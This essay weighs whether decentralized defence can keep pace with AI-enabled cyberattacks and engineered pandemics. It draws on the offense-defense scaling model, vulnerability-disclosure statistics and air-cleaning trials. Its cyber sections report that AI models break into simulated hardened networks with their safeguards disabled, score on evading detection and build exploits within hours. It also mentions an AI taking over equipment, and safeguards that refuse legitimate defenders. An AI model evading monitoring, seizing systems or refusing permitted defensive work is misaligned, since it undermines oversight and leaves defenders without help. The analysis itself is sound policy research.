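Resilience also has an advantage if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. Cleaner air would still prevent influenza and secure software would still stop ordinary thieves, while an unnecessary surveillance system could still be abused. But these benefits don't show that resilience is sufficient. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes resilience as a society's capacity to adapt, and recommends adaptation as a complement to measures that change what AI systems can do. Combining the two is easier to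 defend than choosing one, because nobody yet knows which harms society could absorb.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, proposes a way to combine delay with resilience in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She is responding to people who work on AI safety, many of whom argue that AI will make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release new biological weapons, that the world contains enough people who would do so, and that governments must therefore keep the technology out of those people's hands. She calls her alternative more realistic and less authoritarian.

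Toner would use "adaptation buffers", the intervals between a capability's first appearance and its spread to almost everyone. A new capability is usually expensive at first, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, so only a few developers have it and society has time to prepare. In the earlier example, a capability needs 100,000 chips at first and half as many each year, so a rule that covers only runs of 10,000 chips or more would restrict it for a little over three years. To prevent proliferation after that, the authorities would have to keep lowering the threshold. Under Toner's approach, they could let the capability spread because defenders had used the three years to prepare.

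The interval may be much shorter than that, since open-weight models usually follow the best closed ones within months. Defenders can also be slow to apply a repair that is ready, as they were with Heartbleed. The interval helps only if defenders learn about the capability at the start and have the means and a reason to act. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities early and give trusted defenders early access, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Some of this would probably have to be compulsory.

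Buterin's emergency measure would lengthen the buffer. If liability rules proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. In one design, a component in industrial AI chips would let them run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them not connected to the military, signed an authorization every week. Since one set of signatures would serve every chip, the signatories couldn't exempt a favoured company or army. The scheme would not cover consumer computers. He regards the pause as temporary because he expects that in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer can do today.

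This is a narrow form of centralized control. The three bodies could not read anybody's messages or choose who builds AI. But any one of them could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, so a government that captured one body could threaten to shut it down. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce that danger but make it harder to stop the chips in a real emergency.

Buterin cites polls of his social media followers as part of his case for delay over monopoly. In all nine, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by a decade to letting a single company, government or international body monopolize it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, notes a large selection effect, because people who follow a founder of a decentralized currency naturally distrust central solutions. Nielsen, a physicist who writes about technology, still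 has considerable sympathy with their view.

### When more effort favours the defender

AI will strengthen both attackers and defenders, so premise five depends on the net effect. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. They ask how it changes when both investments grow in the same proportion.

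In their model of cyberattacks, a system has N undiscovered flaws. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the two sides search independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender has missed a share (N − D)/N, so the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither side's effort exceeds N. With ten flaws, the formula gives these results.

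| Effort by each side | Flaws the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use | Effort an attacker needs to expect one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | No amount is enough |

When both sides search a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Past the halfway point, the defender has found so many that few are known only to the attacker. An attacker needs five units to overcome eight units of defence but ten to overcome nine, so defending then takes fewer units than attacking. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and also find it in ground invasions, where a large enough defending army leaves no gap in the front line.

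The pattern arises if four conditions hold: the defender can block an attack at any point it covers fully, enough investment lets it cover every point, lower investment leaves gaps the attacker can exploit, and the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. Suppose each interceptor destroys its target nine times out of ten. If the attacker fires ten missiles and the defender ten interceptors, one missile gets through on average, and if each side fires a hundred, ten get through. Greater investment by both sides keeps helping the attacker unless the defender can fill the sky with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might be able to fill the sky, but are far from certain.

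Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens and attacks that deceive people to future work, so their model doesn't yet support Buterin's biological and information defences. Even for software, it shows only that a region favourable to defenders exists. The defender in Anderson's example of a million rare bugs is still far from that region, and better tools for both sides would help attackers for a long time. They also assume that no new flaws appear in the meantime, and that a flaw stops being useful once a defender finds it.

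The model also treats everyone who wants to repair the software as a single defender, so it can't show whether thousands of separate owners would defend themselves as well as one coordinated organization. It further assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Similarity between AI models makes rivals weaker checks on one another, but it could be an advantage in repairing software, provided that defenders get to search first.

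### Who pays for it

Suppose an air-cleaning system costs an office owner $10,000, saves the owner $6,000 in sick leave, and saves other people in the city $20,000 by preventing infections. The city as a whole would gain $16,000, but the owner would lose $4,000 and so probably won't buy it. Nielsen points out that safety and security are often public goods like this, and that markets have historically supplied too little of them. His example is the Covid-19 vaccines, whose makers he thinks captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. In his view, d/acc leaves open the question of how to make safety more profitable.

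Buterin already agreed in 2023 that the pursuit of profit would not automatically lead to the right technologies. His examples of success include the recovery of the ozone layer, which he credits to international agreements such as the Montreal Protocol, and solar power, which governments as well as companies paid to improve. Both involved governments, so they give little support to the hope that defence will need no government.

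Under quadratic funding, a sponsor tops up donations so that a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives (100 × √1)² = $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it receives only $100. The formula rewards broad support over wealth. Buterin accepts the criticism that it becomes a popularity contest, in which visible products win and the obscure software they depend on gets nothing. By 2025 he had therefore proposed "deep funding", in which jurors answer small questions, such as which of two components contributed more to a project, and AI models compete to extend the jurors' judgements to thousands of other cases.

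These methods divide money, but someone must supply it first. Balvi, a fund that pays for open-source work against airborne disease, began with a windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu coin. Investors have shown some interest too. According to 80,000 Hours, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First created a programme for defensive companies after Buterin's essay. Dourado (2024), in *The political economy of d/acc*, argues that private parties have provided many public goods in the past, and that the same tools could reduce AI risk without centralized control. That seems plausible for particular products, but cleaning the air in every public building would cost far more than any of these efforts has raised.

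Legal liability could create demand for better security without a central budget. Buterin suggests making the owners of computers and laboratories liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Every hospital and factory would have a financial reason to buy it. The incentive weakens for the worst disasters, because a firm with $1 million can't pay for damage of $1 billion and won't insure itself against the difference unless the law requires it. Buterin admits that liability does little about militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

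Large-scale defence probably requires public money. Most decentralists could accept this, since a government that buys air filters gains much less power over people than one that licenses AI. Libertarians who object to the taxes would find it harder to accept.

### Can anyone sort the technologies?

The programme requires someone to decide which technologies favour defence. Buterin calls nuclear weapons offence-favouring and nuclear power neutral, and says that unclear cases do not invalidate the principle, any more than disputes about taxation invalidate the idea of freedom. Nielsen expects the sorting to be very tricky, since many nuclear states describe their weapons as defensive. Defining an offensive technology as one that lets a group kill people would include vaccines, because a group can kill by withholding them. He thinks it is often clearer, though still difficult, to ask whose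 interest a technology serves.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a tool that finds software flaws helps attackers when both sides use it a little and defenders when both use it a lot. This is a more serious difficulty, because nobody can classify the tool as offensive or defensive without knowing how widely people use it and how many flaws remain. The Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic AI risk, summarized Buterin's programme favourably in its newsletter *AISN #27* in 2023, but noted that AI systems able to write code could help attackers as well as defenders.

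Funding defensive technologies requires less certainty about which technologies are defensive than prohibiting offensive ones. A fund can begin with technologies that have almost no use in attack, such as air filters, backup power and food stores, and leave the doubtful cases to the market. If it misjudges a technology, it wastes some money. A government that wants to slow offensive technologies has to decide the doubtful cases too, and a mistake could deprive everyone of something useful. AI is probably the hardest case, and Buterin avoids classifying it as a whole. He prefers AI that works as a tool under close human direction to AI that acts on its own.

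Nielsen's greatest concern is what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilization and would be trivial to make if people knew how. He thinks d/acc is very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he considers it a good start that doesn't address how to avoid discovering them, and he suspects that ignorance is the only sensible protection. Better defences could make some of these recipes less dangerous, but not all of them if Bostrom is right that destruction keeps its advantage in some fields. Keeping the whole world ignorant would require somebody to supervise research in every country, so a decentralist who accepts Nielsen's point must either allow some central control over science or hope that nobody ever finds such a recipe.

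## Whether dispersed defenders can keep up in cybersecurity

Decentralists are more confident about distributed defence in cybersecurity than in any other field, even though a tool that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Their main reason is that developers can run the tool on new code before publishing it, while outsiders usually have to wait until afterwards.

### Searching before the attackers do

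Suppose a new program contains 100 flaws and the developer's best tool finds 80 of them. If the developer fixes those 80, an attacker with the same tool will find few, if any, of the remaining 20. But an attacker with a better tool that finds 95, including the same 80, can exploit 15 of the remaining flaws. The argument therefore requires developers to have tools about as good as the attackers'.

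Buterin calls the "endgame" of cybersecurity "very defense-favoring" for this reason. He expects developers to search for bugs automatically every time they change their code, if everyone has good tools. He thinks some flaws would survive because human intentions are complicated, so a program can do what its author wrote but not what people wanted. Others would survive in unimportant software, where companies would rather write more code than safer code. He thinks neither kind would let an attacker take over a system that keeps people alive.

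He also offers a graph of falling bug rates per thousand lines of code, but it is weak evidence. It comes from a survey that an AI tool, GPT Deep Research, compiled for him, and it assumes top-quality security techniques, which most developers don't use. The total number of flaws can also rise while the rate falls. If the rate halves while developers write three times as much code, the number of flaws grows by half. *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, links AI coding tools to more security debt, meaning weaknesses left unfixed.

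Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives better evidence. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. A well-staffed developer can evidently fix many flaws before an attacker uses them. But if an attacker had had the newer model and Mozilla only the older one, the attacker could have found most of those 271 vulnerabilities.

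### Reports arrive faster than repairs

Open-source projects have had more trouble. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them and by May had listed 23,019 possible flaws, including 6,202 that the model rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6 per cent were real, though only 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, gives the early totals, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated.

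| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, projects received about 21 reports and released about three fixes a day. The security company Tuskira had estimated 25 reports and 1.5 fixes a day for the spring, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). Maintainers, who look after each project's code, were therefore fixing flaws about twice as fast as Tuskira had estimated, but the backlog still tripled.

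Many of the reports in the November total were recent, so 12 per cent understates what maintainers can do with more time. But even if all 629 fixes had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, only 39 per cent of those flaws would have been fixed by November, more than five months later. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some maintainers repair flaws without telling anyone. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, and some of those may be false alarms. Neither unreported fixes nor false alarms seem likely to account for most of the backlog of 4,458.

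Defenders are short of people. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that OpenSSL's security inbox grew from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because so many were poor and written by AI. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reported that Google stopped accepting new submissions to its open-source reward scheme on 1 October. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

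Carefully checking AI findings helps, but it takes time. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

In May, Infosecurity Magazine reported Linus Torvalds's complaint that the Linux kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because many people were running the same AI tools and submitting duplicate findings. The duplicates burden maintainers, but they are encouraging for decentralists because a defender who searches first has an advantage when different people find the same bugs.

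Companies that repair their own code fix it much faster than volunteers do. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Naam says that democratization is the best way to give defenders tools to make "their own sites more secure". He is probably right about organisations like these, but a volunteer with 70 reports to read needs money or colleagues more than another tool for finding bugs.

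### After the repair

A repair protects people only after they install it. The maintainer first has to include it in a released version, and sometimes doesn't. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) describes fixes that exist in a project's main copy but not in the versions people use. Security databases then have to list the flaw, scanners have to detect it, and each organisation has to test the new version in case it breaks something. Tuskira estimates three to five months from the private report to an installed fix in a large company, and longer testing for embedded systems, the small computers inside machines. Tuskira sells security products, so its estimate deserves some caution, but other figures also show long delays. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier, so why fixing them remains hard* (Kumari) cites research collected by IBM and Red Hat, in which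 companies took an average of 55 days to fix serious flaws in applications. In a separate study, half the flaws in third-party components remained unfixed after 358 days.

Attackers now need much less time to exploit a flaw. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Anthropic's security team used Mythos Preview to turn recently disclosed Firefox and Windows flaws into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Developers have traditionally kept a flaw quiet until a repair was ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that this secrecy protects people less than it did, because AI agents can work out an attack from the clues that open projects leave in public.

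Installing security fixes is expensive when each defender has to do it separately. IBM and Red Hat modelled a hypothetical flaw in JAXB, a tool that helps business programs exchange data, and estimated that it would affect 285,000 applications. If each owner fixed their own application, the work would take 5.7 million hours and cost $712.5 million, about 20 hours and $2,500 per application. Mozilla, by contrast, writes one repair and sends it to every Firefox user. Some of the best defence therefore depends on a central update channel, although decentralists have good reason to fear that its owner could misuse it.

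Old and unmaintained systems are the hardest case, because the argument relies on searching for bugs before release, and these systems were released years ago. If the company has closed or the volunteer maintainer has lost interest, nobody will write the fix. A hospital may also keep an old scanner whose software it cannot change. In these cases, better bug-finding helps only the attacker. Buterin's claim about the long run may still hold, since people eventually replace old equipment, but many will still be using it when attackers get better tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to take systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them, and to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The advice is sensible, but a small council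 or clinic may have nobody able to follow it.

### What the newest models can attack

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that its estimate of how quickly this length doubles fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. At the first rate the length nearly triples in a year, and at the second it grows nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were then well above that trend. AISI wasn't sure whether they marked the start of a faster trend, partly because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

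AISI also tests whole attacks on simulated company networks, which it calls ranges.

| Range | What it simulates | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended network that an expert would need about 20 hours to break into | Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A more secure network with no deliberately planted route in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

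The second result, from 1 December 2026, is the newest. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that its researchers had turned off the models' safeguards. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that they had spent five months building and securing the range, and that a model solved it the first time they used it. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

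Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits on this result. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. AISI had switched off some Windows defences for technical reasons, the software lacked updates from September onwards, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, and AISI considers its results a minimum, since bigger budgets or human guidance could improve them.

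In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had critical capabilities. In September it released Astra as its first model to reach Critical, the highest cybersecurity rating in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own scale of dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI (2026), the rating means that the model can find previously unknown security flaws when given the right tools and access. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52 per cent on evading detection, compared with 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so monitoring may remain useful even where prevention fails. This favours defenders who can afford to monitor their networks.

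None of these tests gives the defender a model as good as the attacker's, so they show that attack capabilities have improved very quickly but not which side gains more when both use AI. The closest thing to evidence about both sides is a comparison of how soon attackers get a capability with how long defenders take to use it.

### A head start of four to seven months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates how long defenders have before open models catch up with the best closed ones. Developers can't monitor how people use open models. On short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, it got about as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. In 2025, open models had trailed by six to ten months. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese,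 had safeguards that hardly interfered with the tests. Both were also cheap to run. A long run on a range cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, compared with about $85 with the closed models AISI tested.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the estimate harder to interpret. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's testing centre, found it well behind the leading American models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the American leaders. On a test of exploiting known browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious result, which the American models achieved in about half the cases. But it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, in July, about three months after the first closed model did so. Attackers can rerun an unreliable model if it costs little, so the first success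 may matter more than the average score.

If the lag of four to seven months also applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open model with similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will reproduce the latest jumps. Tuskira's three to five months from report to installed fix would roughly fit within that lag, but only for flaws that maintainers begin to fix at once. Flaws in third-party components last much longer, with a half-life of 358 days. If companies fix the same proportion of remaining flaws each day, 79 per cent would still be unfixed after four months and 66 per cent after seven. Toner's adaptation buffer exists in this field, but on present evidence most defenders won't finish adapting before it ends.

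Naam's prediction that intrusions will get worse before defence wins therefore looks right about the next few years. Recent AI-assisted attacks have targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Reports of these attacks show that attackers are using AI, but not that AI has made successful attacks more common. Whether defence wins depends on whether repairs catch up, and so far they have not.

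### Choosing the trusted defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to lengthen the head start by giving their strongest cyber models to chosen defenders first. Anthropic justified Glasswing by saying that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. Within a month, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. *Expanding Project Glasswing* then announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, all of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) makes a similar case for the company's Daybreak programme, which offers approved defenders two tiers of access.

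Restricted access can still benefit many people when the few partners who have it maintain widely used software. Mozilla's 271 repairs protect everyone who updates Firefox, and the network-security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual in one release. A hospital with a badly configured network gains much less, because no partner is searching that network.

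Defenders outside the vetted-access programmes get much less help from leading models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many were getting high refusal rates from these models, whose safeguards cannot easily distinguish defence from attack. Hugging Face made the same complaint about a closed model when OpenAI's agents attacked the company. In OpenAI's own test, according to CyberScoop, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of complex security requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only to vetted users, completed 95 per cent. The test included offensive tasks, so the gap also reflects how much the restrictions deny to attackers. OpenAI has partnered with 16 large cybersecurity providers, which may help smaller organisations that buy protection from them.

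The strongest case for restricted release is that it is temporary, but rivals can also shorten the restriction. By August, four publicly released closed models had solved The Last Ones, which only Mythos Preview could do in April. Those models' safeguards still offered some protection, but Glasswing's partners no longer had exclusive use of that level of ability. Both companies have also widened access as rivals caught up, roughly as someone who favours a delay over a permanent restriction would want.

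The selection itself is harder to defend. In a post quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI wrote that it does not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", yet its staff decide who qualifies for Daybreak. Companies have sensible reasons to check applicants, and nobody has shown that OpenAI or Anthropic refused a competent defender for commercial or political reasons. But rejected applicants have no independent body to appeal to. Governments can also intervene. In June the American administration applied export-control directives to Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos, and Anthropic disabled customer access. Hugging Face was able to try Fable 5 in July, so the interruption did not last for everyone, but a defender who relied on the model could have lost it without doing anything wrong. This interruption is the best evidence for the decentralist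 objection because it actually happened.

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to create a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure, with the Treasury and the Pentagon among its partners. It would not decide who may build AI, and maintainers could use the help. But a list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to spies and thieves, as the Athens wiretapping equipment was, and Ross Anderson's complaint that governments delay repairs in order to exploit flaws applies directly to a programme that includes the Pentagon.

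Anthropic's disclosure page partly guards against such secrecy. For each listed finding, the company publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the details that does not reveal them. When it later releases the details, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that they have not been altered. In November the list held 7,349 findings out of 37,966 candidates, most of which nobody outside the company had yet reviewed. The method cannot expose flaws missing from the list.

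## Whether societies can be hardened against engineered pandemics

Pessimists consider distributed defence weakest in biology, mainly because people have to install air filters one building at a time, while a software company can send one repair to millions of computers. If an engineered disease could spread faster than people can protect themselves, the decentralists' fifth premise would fail where failure would do the most harm.

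Buterin suggests that improving air quality with filters, ventilation and germicidal lamps might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold. Telling infected people immediately that they need to quarantine might cut it threefold, and a general boost to the immune defences of the airways might cut it 1.5-fold. Together, these measures would cut spread eighteenfold (4 × 3 × 1.5), which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. In a population without immunity, someone with measles infects about 15 others, and an eighteenfold cut would reduce that to 0.83. An outbreak dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average.

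He made this estimate while discussing *AI 2027*, a scenario with superhuman AI and robot factories by 2030. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by then, the second-strongest can install lamps and filters in buildings. He agrees that many of these measures are unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. The eighteenfold figure is therefore a guess at what is technically possible, and most of it depends on the measures being in place almost everywhere.

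### The unprotected tenth

Let c be the share of transmission that happens where all three measures work. Each case of a disease like measles then infects

15 × (1 − c + c / 18)

other people. If c is 90 per cent, this comes to 15 × (0.10 + 0.05) = 2.25, and the outbreak keeps growing. The unprotected tenth contributes 1.5 of the 2.25, enough to sustain the outbreak by itself. Less contagious diseases are much easier to stop.

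| People each case infects with no measures | With 70% coverage | With 90% coverage | With 99% coverage | Coverage needed to stop the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (roughly the first strain of Covid-19) | 1.02 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 71% |
| 6 | 2.03 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 88% |
| 15 (measles) | 5.08 | 2.25 | 0.98 | 99% |

The formula assumes that each place has all three measures or none. If each measure instead missed a different tenth of transmission at random, a case of the measles-like disease would infect 1.37 others, and 97 per cent coverage would be enough. The formula also assumes that the effects of the measures multiply, but someone who learns of an infection and stays at home may still infect their family, in rooms that probably have no filter.

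Other simplifications make the formula too pessimistic. It leaves out immunity and the fear that would keep many people at home during a lethal pandemic. Coverage also means the share of transmission, not the share of buildings. If most infections happen in crowded places such as schools, hospitals and trains, protecting a minority of buildings could cover most transmission.

Partial coverage also slows an outbreak. Starting from 100 cases, a disease that spreads from each case to 15 others would pass a billion new cases at the sixth step of infection, if it never ran short of people to infect. If each case infected 2.25 others, it would take twenty steps. At ten days per step, that is more than six months instead of two. The delay helps only if people use it to make a vaccine or distribute protective equipment.

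### What the air trials found

Laboratory tests have shown that filters and ultraviolet light remove microbes from the air, but results in occupied buildings have been disappointing. In July 2026, University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* reported the largest real-world study so far of whether HEPA filters, which trap very fine particles, reduce infections in care homes. Researchers randomly assigned 91 English care homes to run the filters day and night for a winter or to carry on as usual. The filters made no difference to respiratory infections, hospital admissions or staff sickness. The Bristol team reported high compliance, although the headline of CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* suggests that filters work only if people use them properly.

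The team did not measure the air, so nobody knows whether the filters failed to clean it or cleaned it while residents caught infections by touch. Stronger ventilation might still help if the filters failed, but if residents were infected by touch, no amount of clean air would produce Buterin's estimated fourfold cut in a care home.

Conventional germicidal ultraviolet lamps did slightly better. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, switched lamps on and off in the shared areas of four Australian care homes over two years. Respiratory infections were 9 per cent lower with the lamps on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second analysis, of the long-term trend, found a statistically significant reduction of 12 per cent. In a commentary quoted by Facilities Dive, the Harvard researcher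 Michael Klompas said that the data on air cleaning so far "show a limited impact on preventing infections".

A 9 per cent cut is a reduction by a factor of 1.1, whereas Buterin assumes a factor of four. But the Australian lamps were in corridors and dining rooms, not bedrooms, and staff and visitors kept bringing infections in from unprotected buildings. A trial in a few homes can't show what would happen if every building had lamps. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, proposed testing lamps in isolated places such as long-haul ships, which come closer to that situation.

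He puts more hope in far-UVC, ultraviolet light of a shorter wavelength that kills microbes but hardly penetrates the outer layers of skin and eyes, so the lamps can stay on while people are in the room. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, tested the lamps in Danish care homes for six months. One home had lamps in its common rooms, a second had them in bedrooms too, and ten had none. After adjustment for age, the first home had 88 per cent fewer hospital-treated infections than the homes without lamps. The second had 31 per cent fewer, a difference that could be chance.

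These numbers probably overstate the lamps' benefit. The study did not assign homes at random, and the home with the best result had younger residents and cleaned its common rooms every day. The home with more lamps did worse. The count also included infections that come from a patient's own bacteria, which no lamp would prevent, and one of the researchers worked for the lamps' manufacturer. Kristensen and colleagues call their findings preliminary and want a randomized trial.

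No randomized trial in occupied buildings yet supports the fourfold figure for better air, but more evidence should follow. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a randomized trial of ultraviolet devices in French nursing homes. Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, is paying several teams to test far-UVC and expected first results in mid-2026, according to UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025).

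### Warning people in time

Finding a new disease early looks more achievable. Ordinary tests look for pathogens already described, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal an unknown pathogen as its share of the samples grows. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that sequencing samples from aircraft, airports and perhaps hospital patients could reliably detect any exponentially spreading threat for a couple of billion dollars a year. Covering only air travellers might cost tens or hundreds of millions. SecureBio has a team, formerly called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, that develops these detection methods, and it lists studies of both wastewater and indoor air.

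This would tell a government that a disease is spreading. Buterin's threefold cut also requires each infected person to find out within hours and then stay away from others. Esvelt expects even the best testing and contact tracing to fail against something that spreads as fast as influenza, which people often pass on about two and a half days after catching it. Sensors in buildings might help. *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (Zimmer 2026) describes a demonstration in which a device measured an airborne dust mite allergen, not a virus, almost in real time. That measurement used to take two days.

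Of Buterin's three measures, early warning could most easily turn into surveillance, since a state that knows who is infected also knows where they have been. Esvelt proposes a design that decentralists should like, in which phones exchange random codes with nearby phones and keep an encrypted record on the device. If someone tested positive, other users would learn only that, for example, a contact of a contact was infected, and could decide for themselves how careful to be. He would build this into phone operating systems and leave it switched off until a pandemic. The design shares a weakness with Bostrom's turnkey system, because whoever controls the operating system could change what the software records. Open code and independent checks would reduce that risk.

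Vaccines alone probably can't close the gap. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that the Omicron variant of Covid-19 infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States in the 100 days after scientists sequenced it. Several programmes aim to have a new vaccine approved within 100 days, which he considers much too slow for a disease released in several places at once. In the earlier calculation, an unchecked measles-like disease would pass a billion cases by day 60. With 90 per cent coverage, it would reach a billion on day 200, leaving 100 days after approval to manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

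### One release, every building

An attacker needs to succeed only once, and chooses where and when. Defenders have to protect nearly every crowded room in advance, because nobody can refit a country's buildings in two months. Cybersecurity has a similar problem with old machines, but a hospital can take a vulnerable scanner off its network, while its patients have to keep breathing the air in the building.

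Deterrence doesn't remove this asymmetry either. Buterin argues that a good chance that an attack would partly fail would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. Esvelt divides human adversaries into states, extremists who want to coerce others, and "zealots" who want mass death for its own sake. He thinks zealots can't be deterred, and a plan that might kill only a tenth as many people as intended could still appeal to them. Bostrom calls such people the "apocalyptic residual". Esvelt's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with a biological weapons programme run by a trained virologist.

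Cost explains much of the slow construction. In 2022 Esvelt estimated that far-UVC lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres. He also cited an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the American economy about $2,000 a year per worker. If each worker has 10 square metres of office, illness among the ten workers in 100 square metres costs $20,000 a year. At those prices, an employer would break even only if the lamps prevented between half and all of the illness, including what staff catch from their children. At the 12 per cent reduction found in the Australian trial, the lamps would save $2,400 a year. Prices have since fallen, and some far-UVC lamps now sell for about $500, so buying them may soon make financial sense. That depends on proof that they work, which is still lacking.

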